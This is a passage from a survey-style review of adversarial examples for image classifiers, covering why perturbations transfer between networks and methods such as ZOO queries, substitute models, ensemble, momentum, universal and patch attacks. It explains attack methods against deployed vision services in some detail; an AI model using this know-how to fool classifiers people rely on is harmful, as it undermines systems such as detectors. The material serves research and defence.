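The victim's ordinary mistakes can also inflate the result. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, the attack towards the least likely label had a transfer rate of 13%, but the victim mislabelled 32% of all the altered images. Inception v3 labels about 78% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 13% of those is only about 10% of all photographs. Nearly all the remaining 22 percentage points must come from photographs that the source had mislabelled before the attack.

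Even the 13% may be slightly too high, because the researchers checked the source model's label for each original photograph but not the victim's. Lindqvist used the same definition, so some of the 6% to 17% reported for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack may also be ordinary errors rather than effects of the attack. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem through their choice of photographs.

Comparing two attacks is even harder, since one may transfer better only because it changes the image more. On one sample image in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019), the first successful change from an attack that lowers contrast had about 12,000 times the mean squared error of the first one from DeepFool.

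To make the comparison fairer, Petrov and Hospedales chose about 500 photographs that five networks all labelled correctly with at least 98% confidence, so that random changes would be less likely to succeed. They ran each attack at a strong setting, then capped every pixel change at the same maximum and rounded the values to whole brightness levels before testing the images on the other networks. Because images with the same largest change can still look very different, they also compared the images using SSIM, a measure of how much of a picture's structure survives.

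This procedure has a drawback for attacks that look for the smallest possible change. Petrov and Hospedales ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with settings that made its changes much larger than necessary, then trimmed them. Their result measures how often the trimmed images transfer, which may differ from the rate for the minimal changes the attack normally produces.

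## Why a perturbation stays with one model or carries over

Suppose two linear models classify a picture with three pixels, (0.5, 0.4, 0.2). Model A subtracts the second pixel from the first, and model B subtracts the third from the first. Each labels the picture "cat" if its result is above zero. An attacker with only model A might try these changes.

| Change | A's score | B's score | Models fooled |
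|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | – |
| Raise pixel 2 by 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.30 | A |
| Lower pixel 1 by 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.19 | A |
| Lower pixel 1 by 0.35 | −0.25 | −0.05 | A and B |

No increase in the second pixel can fool B, because B ignores that pixel. Both models use the first pixel, but lowering it by 0.11 fools only A, because that change goes just past A's decision boundary and B's is further away.

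A gradient attack on A runs into both problems at once, because it lowers the first pixel and raises the second by the same amount. A changes its label once that amount passes 0.05, but B only once it passes 0.3, which is six times as far. For linear models, the smallest change that fools the source has to grow by a factor of

(d_B / d_A) / cos θ,

where d_A and d_B are the shortest L2 distances from the picture to the two boundaries and θ is the angle between the two gradients. Here B's boundary is three times as far away as A's, and cos θ is 0.5, which gives the factor of six. If cos θ is zero or negative, no enlargement works.

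### Stopping just past the boundary

Attacks that look for the smallest change, such as DeepFool, leave the image almost on the source model's decision boundary. The κ (kappa) setting in Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack pushes the image further past that boundary. With κ at 20 instead of zero, the loss keeps falling until the target label's logit exceeds every other logit by at least 20, which gives each other label a softmax score of about two billionths or less.

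Carlini and Wagner tested transfer between two networks of the same design, each trained on half of the MNIST training digits. The transfer rate rose linearly as κ, the attack's confidence parameter, went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the victim was a network trained with defensive distillation, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation had made that network's gradients useless to earlier attackers, but an attacker who computes the image on another network doesn't need them. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing any new defence against high-confidence images transferred in this way.

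A more confident mistake usually requires a larger change to the image, so raising κ probably helps a perturbation carry over to other models partly by making it larger. Enlarging the 2013 perturbations had a similar effect.

Fooling the source model by a wide margin doesn't always make an attack transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with ten steps of PGD, which keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. They used 500 photographs that all the tested models labelled correctly. With changes of up to 4 brightness levels, the images fooled ResNet-50 every time but fooled three newer designs only 2.8% of the time on average. Raising the limit to 16 levels increased that average to 6.2%. The attacks seem to transfer poorly between these networks mainly because they change features the other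 models don't rely on.

### Following one network too closely

Each time a repeated-step attack recomputes the gradient of a deep network, the new gradient depends on how that network's loss curves around that image. The attack adapts to these details much as an overfitted model adapts to its training examples. This would explain why repeated steps fooled Inception v3 more often than a single step did, but a smaller share of the images that fooled it also fooled other models.

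*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) provides similar evidence. It compares two attacks on 60 models that label a picture of a face as real or manipulated: a version of AutoAttack, and a Carlini-Wagner attack that averages the loss over small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise. Both fooled the source model on more than 99% of images. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average and the averaging attack 19.52%. A perturbation that has to survive a slight rotation can't depend on the exact position of every pixel. But the averaging attack also used a confidence setting of 1, so a wider margin may account for some of the difference.

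Changes to a few pixels also carry over less predictably than changes spread over the whole picture. Suppose the source and victim are linear models, each with 1,024 weights drawn from a bell curve, and the two sets of weights have a correlation of 0.5. If the attacker changes every pixel in proportion to the source's weights, the victim's score typically moves 47% to 53% as far as the source's. If the attacker changes only the pixel with the source's largest weight, the average is still 50%, but the typical range is about 23% to 77%. When the victim's score moves too little, the attacker can strengthen a faint change, but can't push a pixel past fully black or white.

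In a deep network, the effect of a pixel also depends on the pixels around it, so two networks can differ in more ways. The direct evidence is limited and comes mainly from the local-search images, which Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tested only on variants of the source network.

### Why a chosen label is harder to carry over

A targeted attack transfers only if the victim model gives the chosen label the highest score, so the regions for the wrong labels have to lie in similar places in both models.

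In the tests by Wang and colleagues, targeted PGD with a limit of 16 levels produced the chosen label for 99.4% of the photographs on the source network, but for none of them on any of the three other networks. The best of six attacks designed for transfer averaged only 11.7%, and 0.3% when the limit was 4 levels.

### The linear account

These causes explain why transfer fails, but not why it happens at all. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, which are extremely rare among the real numbers yet lie close to every one of them. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with a classifier that gets a number's sign wrong only when the number is rational. It would pass any test on randomly drawn numbers, even though there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily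 close to every number.

Goodfellow and colleagues objected that isolated errors like these give no reason to expect two networks to make the same mistakes. They proposed instead that adversarial examples fill broad regions, which can be reached by a long enough step in any direction that has a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss. They moved a handwritten "4" along the gradient-sign direction of a maxout network and plotted the ten logits. The logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges of step size.

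"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" suggests that different models often give the same wrong label because neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier's weights come out much the same on different subsets of the data, because learning generalises. To test this hypothesis, the paper compared a maxout network with two simpler models. A linear softmax classifier repeated the maxout network's wrong labels much more often than a radial-basis network did. The radial-basis network also matched the linear classifier's answer 53.6% of the time, which the paper takes as a sign that it too behaves partly like a linear model. The paper acknowledges that the hypothesis doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

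Carlini and Wagner found further support by measuring the target label's logit along the straight line from each original image to its altered version. For 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption more strictly. Their algorithm finds every point at which a line crosses between a ReLU network's linear regions, and they applied it to the line between an image and its gradient-sign version. If the network were linear around the image, the line would stay within one region, but it crossed many. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction. The gradients along the line also differed from the gradient at the original image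 by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the linear account's basic assumption is false.

The two findings are compatible because a score can rise steadily along one line while the gradient changes a great deal in other directions. Suppose the line runs in the first direction, and the gradient is (1, 0) at the original image and (1, 2.5) a little further along. The change is 2.5 times as long as the original gradient, but the slope along the line is still 1.

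So the strict version of the linear account, which puts the image and its altered copy in a single linear region, is wrong. Transfer requires only that the victim's loss keep rising along the direction computed on the source. Sotoudeh and Thakur didn't test that, because they never gave one network's images to another. Their result fits the idea of overfitting, since a repeated-step attack on a network whose gradient changes this much has plenty of local detail to follow.

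### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin had already disputed the linear account on other grounds. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many tiny changes add up when a picture has many pixels. Tanay and Griffin replied that the classifier's score for the unaltered picture adds up over the same pixels, so the change doesn't grow relative to the score. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, added a little noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took changes with an L2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

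They also built a task on which a linear model has no adversarial examples. The left half of each picture was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and give equal weight to every pixel in the right half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to cross the classifier's boundary, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

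Their own explanation is that real pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and that a decision boundary can tilt until it lies close to all the real pictures. Suppose the first of two pixels is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, while the second always stays within 0.001 of 0.5. The rule "x₁ − 0.5 is above zero" separates the classes, and an attacker has to change the first pixel by 0.5. Now add 100 × (x₂ − 0.5) to the score. On real pictures, the new term stays between −0.1 and 0.1, so every label stays the same. But lowering the second pixel from 0.5 by just over 0.005 now changes the label from cat to dog.

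In their main experiment, Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers on 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting every training example. They measured the angle between each classifier's weights and the direction from one class's average picture to the other's. The angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and about 83 degrees with the weakest. The weakly regularised classifiers made almost no errors on the training digits but more on new ones, and the changes that fooled them were faint and looked like noise. Tanay and Griffin suggest that the perturbations that fool deep networks also come from overfitting.

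The paper proposing the boundary-tilting explanation reports no transfer experiment, but the explanation has consequences for transfer. If a model's boundary tilts to fit accidents in its training images, the boundary of a second model trained on other images should tilt differently, and a perturbation made for the first model should not fool the second. Overfitting alone therefore can't explain why MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data shared many errors once the perturbations were enlarged.

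However, some tilting could be common to many models. Rescaling the pixels before training is routine, and it tilted the 3-versus-7 classifier to about 86 degrees even with the best level of regularisation, while slightly improving its accuracy. Two models trained on data prepared in the same way might well tilt in the same direction.

### Overlapping directions

In 2017, Florian Tramèr and colleagues studied how many independent directions of change to an image lead to an error. For a given image, they constructed perturbations at right angles to one another, each partly aligned with the source model's gradient, and checked which fooled the source model and which also fooled a second model. They found that adversarial examples fill a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a substantial part of it.

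In a linear model, the number of directions that fool the model depends on how far the attacker can move the input. If the attacker can move it L times the shortest distance to the boundary, a direction works as long as at least 1/L of the movement goes straight towards the boundary. At most L² directions at right angles to one another meet that condition, so an attacker who can move five times the shortest distance has up to 25 to choose from, compared with one at the shortest distance. Having more directions makes it more likely that some also fool the victim model, which helps to explain why larger changes transfer better.

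If two models' sensitive directions overlap substantially, something other than chance must be the cause. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, so a direction from one random 25-dimensional subspace would have only about 3% of its squared length inside another such subspace.

Wang and colleagues measured this kind of agreement in newer classifiers. They used the gradient to mark each pixel value as sensitive to brightening, sensitive to darkening or insensitive, then compared the resulting maps. The maps of two ordinarily trained networks had almost nothing in common. Adversarially trained networks had maps that partly agreed, even when their designs differed, and attacks transferred better between these networks.

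### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed a reason for the overlap in 2019. A network learns whatever patterns help it predict the labels, including some too faint for people to notice or use. These patterns are real properties of the data, so different networks trained on similar data learn many of the same ones. An attacker who alters a shared pattern can fool every network that learned it.

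In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019), researchers altered training pictures so that a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then stored the picture under that label. To a person, the new dataset was full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as cats. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the perturbations must have contained information that helps to tell cats from dogs. The network designs that learned most from this dataset were also the ones most often fooled by transferred attacks.

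If this account is right, transfer should depend on what the two models learned from as well as on their designs. Mamede and colleagues could separate these influences because their 60 detectors covered every combination of six designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training pictures. For each characteristic, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that didn't, holding the other two characteristics fixed. The table shows how many percentage points each shared characteristic added to the success rate.

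| What source and victim share | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training pictures | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The feature account fits the second column well, since pretraining and training pictures matter most there, but it fits the first column less well. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks of the same design may respond similarly to small changes even after different training, and that AutoAttack exploits this similarity more. They trained each detector only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training. The detectors also have only two labels, so we can't infer from them how a chosen label transfers among 1,000.

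Whether an attack on a given image transfers depends heavily on the source model. For each image and victim, Mamede and colleagues checked whether a version from any permitted source worked. They excluded sources that had the victim's design or were trained on all the manipulated pictures used to train the victim. At least one version worked in 64.5% of cases. This is an upper limit, because an attacker with no access to the victim couldn't know which version would work, but it shows that low average transfer doesn't make a victim safe.

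### Transfer from adversarially trained models

Adversarial training should make a network rely less on faint patterns, because the attacker changes them throughout training. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) studied how adversarial training affects transfer. They used four small network designs as sources and eight larger ones as victims, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 16 brightness levels, using an attack designed for transfer. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on the altered images, so lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

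| Source | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The fairest comparison is within a column, where the victims are the same. Replacing ordinary source models with adversarially trained ones made the attack stronger in both columns, and much stronger against adversarially trained victims. Comparing across a row is less reliable because the figures also include mistakes the victims would have made on unaltered photographs.

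Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with plain PGD. At a perturbation size of 16 levels, images computed on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50. They warn that changes this large may simply damage the picture's content. Size alone isn't enough, since the ResNet-50 images rarely fooled the networks, but an adversarially trained source may direct the changes at the visible object.

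Adding a third model to the opening example shows why the effect could be lopsided. Suppose model C labels the picture "cat" if the first pixel is above 0.1. To fool C, an attacker has to lower that pixel by more than 0.4, which also fools A and B because both use it. But an attacker can fool A by raising the second pixel, which has no effect on C. If adversarially trained networks rely mostly on conspicuous patterns that ordinary networks also use, attacks should transfer more easily from adversarially trained networks to ordinary ones than the other way round.

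At a limit of 4 levels, Wang and colleagues found this asymmetry between two versions of ResNet-50. Images computed on the adversarially trained version fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% in the opposite direction. Both rates are low, so a shared design doesn't guarantee transfer when the training differs this much. Mamede and colleagues' detectors all had ordinary training, which may be why a shared design helped transfer more in their case.

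Transfer between adversarially trained models can look weak because these models are hard to fool even with a direct attack. PGD images computed on the adversarially trained Swin-B fooled an adversarially trained ViT-B 13.6% of the time, but a direct attack on ViT-B succeeded only 42.0% of the time. The gap between transferred and direct attacks was smaller in a vision-language model that Wang and colleagues ran with several interchangeable image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers for the language model. Images computed with one adversarially trained encoder, FARE, caused wrong answers 11.6% of the time with another, SimCLIP, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack through SimCLIP. Images computed with the ordinary CLIP encoder never worked on SimCLIP.

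### Which account fits which measurement

The accounts explain different things, so several can be true at once. The linear and subspace accounts describe the directions in which errors lie, and the feature account gives a possible reason why two models share those directions. Boundary tilting explains why the smallest successful change can be so faint.

| Measurement | Explanation that fits best | Idea that it counts against |
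|---|---|---|
| Enlarged changes transfer much better | A longer step crosses the victim's boundary in more directions | Isolated pockets of error |
| A linear classifier often repeats a deep network's wrong label on digits | Both have learned similar weights from the data | Isolated pockets of error |
| Networks trained on separate digits share errors | Both have learned the same predictive patterns | Tilting caused only by overfitting |
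| Successful single-step images transfer more often than repeated-step ones | Repeated steps adapt to the source's own curves | A strictly linear network |
| Chosen labels rarely carry over on ImageNet | Networks arrange the regions for wrong labels differently | All networks closely resembling one linear classifier |
| Attacks transfer from adversarially trained models to ordinary ones better than the reverse | Ordinary models also use the conspicuous patterns | Shared design as the main cause |

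The near-zero rates in the fifth row are also hard to explain with the feature account. If a targeted attack on an ordinary network mostly added patterns that every network associates with the chosen label, other networks should give that label fairly often. Much of what such an attack adds probably affects only the source network.

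## Attacks designed to work on models the attacker has not seen

Most early attacks looked for a change that would make one model mislabel one picture, and many of them looked for the smallest such change. The result often depended on details of that model, which is no use to an attacker who can't see the victim. From 2016, some researchers designed attacks for transfer instead. They allowed larger changes and searched for ones that worked on several models, on many photographs or under varied conditions such as rotation. In general form, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

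the average of loss_m(T(x + δ)) over models m, pictures x and conditions T,

while keeping the size of δ at or below a limit ε. The repeated-step attack is the special case with one model, one picture and no conditions.

The three-pixel picture from the previous section, (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), shows the benefit of averaging over models. Model A subtracts the second pixel from the first, and model B subtracts the third from the first. Both results are above zero, so both models label the picture "cat". A gradient-sign step computed on A fools B only if it exceeds 0.3 per pixel. A step computed on the average of the two results lowers the first pixel and raises the other two, and it fools both models once it exceeds 0.15. A third model, which labels a picture "cat" whenever the first pixel is above 0.1, keeps that label until the step reaches 0.4. Fooling several models therefore makes it more likely,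 but not certain, that the picture will fool an unseen one.

### Querying the victim directly

An attacker without the victim's weights can also avoid the need for transfer by computing the image on the victim itself, using queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this by estimating the gradient one pixel value at a time. The attacker submits two copies of the picture, one with the value raised by h = 0.0001 and one with it lowered by the same amount, and computes

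(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h.

The loss f is the one from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, with the logarithms of the scores in place of the logits. This gives the same result because softmax divides every label's exponentiated logit by the same total, which leaves the differences between the logarithms equal to the differences between the logits. In the introduction's example, logits of 2 and 1 give scores of about 67% and 24%, and the logarithms of those scores also differ by 1.

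A white-box attacker gets the whole gradient from one pass of backpropagation. An attacker who can only query the model has to estimate the gradient, using two queries for each input value. Inception v3 takes 268,203 values per picture, so one estimate needs 536,406 queries, and an attack can need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of queries by estimating and updating only 128 values per round. They also computed the perturbation at 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit the photograph. For difficult photographs, they raised the resolution in stages and concentrated on the regions that had already changed most.

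In 1,500 rounds, or about 20 minutes per photograph, the attack made Inception v3 mislabel 88.9% of 150 photographs. Those rounds took 192,000 gradient estimates per photograph, which required 384,000 queries. The one-pixel attack used an average of 12,400 to 25,600. The changes made to the photographs had an average L2 size of 1.20, compared with 0.37 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Targeted attacks took far more queries, and one first got a bagel labeled "grand piano" in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

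A change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness level, so an ordinary image file can't store the test pictures. The attacker needs a service that accepts finer values and returns precise scores.

### Training a substitute on the victim's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used queries in a different way. They trained their own copy of the victim, called a substitute, and relied on transfer for the attack itself. The method needs only labels:

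1. Collect a few pictures of the right kind, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Submit them to the victim and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute on those labels.
4. For each picture, take a small step along the signs of the gradient of the substitute's score for the victim's label, and save the result as a new picture.
5. Add the new pictures to the collection and return to step 2.

Each round doubles the collection. Step 4 adds pictures in the directions where the substitute's output changes fastest, which helps the substitute learn the victim's decision boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues queried the victim with Gaussian noise instead, the substitute learned nothing useful. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker computes adversarial examples on it with any white-box method and submits them to the victim.

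Papernot and colleagues first attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks automatically on data its customers uploaded. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got back a network with 94.97% accuracy that they could query but not inspect. They trained one substitute starting from 150 MNIST test digits, and another from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the second substitute had used 6,400 labels.

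With a gradient-sign step of 0.3, MetaMind's network mislabelled 84.24% of the digits altered using the first substitute and 78.72% of those altered using the second. About 5 percentage points of each figure could be mistakes the network would have made without the attack. A step of 0.3 is nearly a third of the range from black to white, so the speckle is easy to see, though people can still read the digits.

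The substitutes were much less accurate than the victim, at 81.20% and 67.00% on ordinary test digits. In a second experiment on German traffic signs, images made with a substitute that was 60.12% accurate transferred about as well as, or better than, those made with substitutes that were 71.42% accurate. Transfer rates for the traffic signs were between 64% and 69%.

Papernot and colleagues also concluded that the substitute's design has little effect, but their figures give some reason to doubt this. Against a locally trained MNIST network, the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76% across nine designs. A copy of the victim's design had the highest rate, and removing all the convolutional layers caused the largest drop.

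Papernot's group then attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, which the group had trained on its own accounts. For the substitutes, it used logistic regression, a simple linear method. Amazon's model mislabelled 96.19% of the altered inputs and Google's 88.94%, and the group reports that the attack needed labels for only 800 inputs. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google product was the Prediction API, which customers trained on their own data, rather than Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on its own large dataset.

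Chen and colleagues compared attacks developed on substitute models with attacks that queried the victim model directly. Each substitute had the same architecture as its victim. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | MNIST, any wrong label | MNIST, chosen label | CIFAR-10, any wrong label | CIFAR-10, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute with one gradient-sign step | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
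| Substitute with Carlini and Wagner's attack | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 5.3% |
| ZOO | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |

Direct queries were clearly more reliable than substitutes, especially when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. But ZOO starts again for every picture, and on MNIST it could use 768,000 queries for each trial value of the constant c. With a substitute, the attacker queries the victim only during training and can then alter any number of pictures without contacting it again. Chen and colleagues considered substitutes impractical for a network as large as Inception v3, because training one would take a huge number of labelled pictures.

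### Attacking several models together

Liu and colleagues avoided queries altogether by computing each image on several public ImageNet networks. For a targeted attack on k source models, they minimised

−log(α₁S₁(x′) + α₂S₂(x′) + … + αₖSₖ(x′)) + λ·d(x, x′).

Here Sᵢ(x′) is the score that model i gives the chosen label for the altered picture x′, the weights α add up to 1, and d is the distance from the original picture x. They set λ to zero, so the objective did not penalize large changes. They gave four networks equal weight and tested the altered pictures on the fifth.

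| Unseen victim | Chosen label, one source | Chosen label, four sources | Any wrong label, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 95% |

The targeted images made using four source models had larger changes than those made using one (about 30 brightness levels RMS, compared with 23), but size doesn't explain the improvement, because enlarging the single-source changes to a similar size barely helped. For untargeted attacks, the ensemble reached near-perfect success rates with smaller changes (17 to 18 levels). The ResNets were probably easier targets because each had two closely related models among the sources, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had none.

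The ensemble attack didn't always succeed on the models used to create it, which gave the chosen label for 63% to 99% of the images. The objective depends only on the models' average score, so the attack can do well on it while failing on one model. If three models score the chosen label at 95% and the fourth at 5%, the average is 72.5% and the attacker has little left to gain.

Single-step targeted attacks on the ensemble transferred no better than those on one network. Liu and colleagues found that different networks' gradients for the same photograph were almost perpendicular. If four gradients are equally long and exactly perpendicular, their sum lies at 60 degrees to each, so a step along the sum must be twice as long to affect each network as much as a step along that network's own gradient. A small step along the sum would barely affect a fifth network whose gradient was perpendicular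 to all four, because that gradient would also be perpendicular to the sum. This may partly explain why attacks needed such large changes to transfer between these networks.

The ensemble images also worked better on Clarifai, the commercial image-labelling service. It gave unrelated labels to 76% of the targeted images made on four networks, compared with 57% of those made on VGG-16 alone. The share of images given labels close to the chosen one rose from 2% to 18%.

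### Adding momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, kept the ordinary loss and changed how the attacker follows the gradient. Their attack takes repeated steps, but each step depends on a running total of the gradients so far:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇J(xₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁).

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The constant μ sets how much of the old total to keep. Transfer was best when μ was about 1. When μ is exactly 1, the total is the sum of all the scaled gradients.

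Suppose the rescaled gradients for one pixel over four steps are in the proportions +5, −3, +4 and −2. The plain repeated-step attack moves the pixel up, down, up and down by equal amounts, so it ends where it began. With momentum, the running totals are 5, 2, 6 and 4, which are all positive, so the pixel moves up every time.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs that all their networks labelled correctly, changing each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels over ten steps. Three of the target networks had been trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples computed on other models to the training data. The table shows how often adversarial images computed on Inception v3 fooled each network.

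| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Three adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 5–11% |
| Repeated steps | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4–8% |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 8–15% |

Adding momentum to the repeated steps more than doubled their success rate on the ordinary victim models without weakening the attack on the source model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the plain attack's success rate fell with extra steps, while the momentum version's levelled off. Dong and colleagues think that plain steps get stuck in small regions of error specific to the source model, and that steadier steps carry the image past them. They also mention a simpler possibility, that steadier steps give the perturbation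 a larger L2 size within the same L-infinity limit, as in the example above, and that larger changes transfer better. Their experiments don't separate the two effects.

They then attacked three networks at a time by averaging the logits, and tested the images on a fourth. Images made with momentum fooled the unseen network 70% to 88% of the time, compared with 44% to 72% for plain repeated steps and 36% to 46% for a single step. With one source, a single step had usually transferred better than plain repeated steps, but with three sources, plain repeated steps transferred better in every test. This fits the idea that repeated steps overfit their source, since an attack on three networks can rely less on the peculiarities of any one. Averaging the logits also gave success rates 3 to 5 percentage points higher than averaging the scores, which was the method Liu and colleagues had used.

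Adversarially trained networks were harder to fool. Even when it used six source networks, including the other two adversarially trained ones, the momentum attack succeeded on the unseen network only 23% to 40% of the time. It still won both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, where the organisers ran every attack against every submitted defence.

### One perturbation for most photographs

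The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation v that would change a network's labels for most photographs. They started with v at zero and went through a set of photographs one by one. Whenever adding v did not change a photograph's label, they used DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would, added it to v, and brought v back within the size limit. They repeated this until v changed the labels of a large enough share of the set.

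A linear model shows why one perturbation can work on many pictures. In the four-pixel example from the introduction, adding (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) raises g by 0.6 for every picture, as long as no pixel leaves its range. Every picture with g between −0.6 and 0 changes from cat to dog, and pictures already labeled dog keep that label. Similarly, the universal perturbation for GoogLeNet moved most photographs to a few dominant labels.

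Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 training photographs, changing no pixel by more than 10 brightness levels. They then tested it on 50,000 other photographs, first with the network it was computed on and then with five others. The first test measures transfer between images, while the second also requires transfer between models.

| Source network | New photographs, source network | New photographs, other networks |
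|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42–72% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 40–74% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39–46% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 56–73% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 54–74% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 46–51% |

How well a perturbation works on new photographs doesn't predict how well it works on new networks. The perturbation computed on VGG-F had the highest success rate of any on its own network, but it fooled VGG-16 and VGG-19 only 42% of the time. The one computed on VGG-19 had the lowest success rate on its own network but was among the most effective on other networks. The attacker optimised each perturbation over many images but only one model, so transfer between models was a by-product.

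These percentages count every photograph whose label changed, including those the network had already mislabelled. The attack's practical advantage is that the attacker can add the same faint pattern to any new picture without computing a new one. Retraining VGG-F on altered photographs lowered the success rate of a newly computed perturbation only from 93.7% to 76.2%.

### The adversarial patch

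In December 2017, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the change. They replaced part of the picture with a small, brightly visible patch that would produce a chosen label wherever it appeared. The attacker looks for the patch p that maximises

the average of log P(target label | A(p, x, l, t)).

The operation A rotates or resizes the patch according to t and pastes it onto photograph x at position l. The average runs over random photographs, positions, rotations and sizes, so the patch can't depend on the background. Pixels inside the patch can take any value. In a 299-by-299-pixel photograph, a patch covering a tenth of the picture replaces about 8,900 pixels.

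In the best-known demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put a printed patch on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had used VGG-16 as one of the five networks for computing the patch, so this demonstration didn't test transfer.

Brown and colleagues tested transfer by computing a patch on four networks and pasting it into photographs shown to a fifth, with 400 photographs for each patch size. To fool the unseen network reliably, the patch had to cover a much larger area than single-image attacks need. Brown and colleagues contrasted this large area with the one-pixel attack, relying on the high success rate reported in an early version of the one-pixel paper. The patches worked far better than a pasted photograph of a real toaster.

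Brown and colleagues also tried a printed patch on a phone app that recognises objects. It transferred to some extent, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They suggest that the printing may partly explain the limited transfer, since they hadn't restricted the patch to colours that a printer reproduces well.

"Adversarial Patch" suggests that the patch exploits how researchers train classifiers. A training photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most conspicuous one. The patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. This would also explain why a patch can work on many backgrounds, though the paper doesn't test the explanation directly.

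### Images that also misled people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues asked whether an attack that transfers between networks might also affect people. They computed targeted changes on ten networks together, averaging their logits for broad classes such as "dog" and "cat". They trained five of the networks with a layer that imitates the eye by blurring the picture more towards its edges. The changes were 32 brightness levels, large enough to notice on a screen.

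Elsayed and colleagues first tested the images on two networks outside the ensemble, where the attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time. The test favored the attacks because the researchers had kept only images that fooled most or all of the ensemble's ten networks, and both test networks shared designs with networks in the ensemble.

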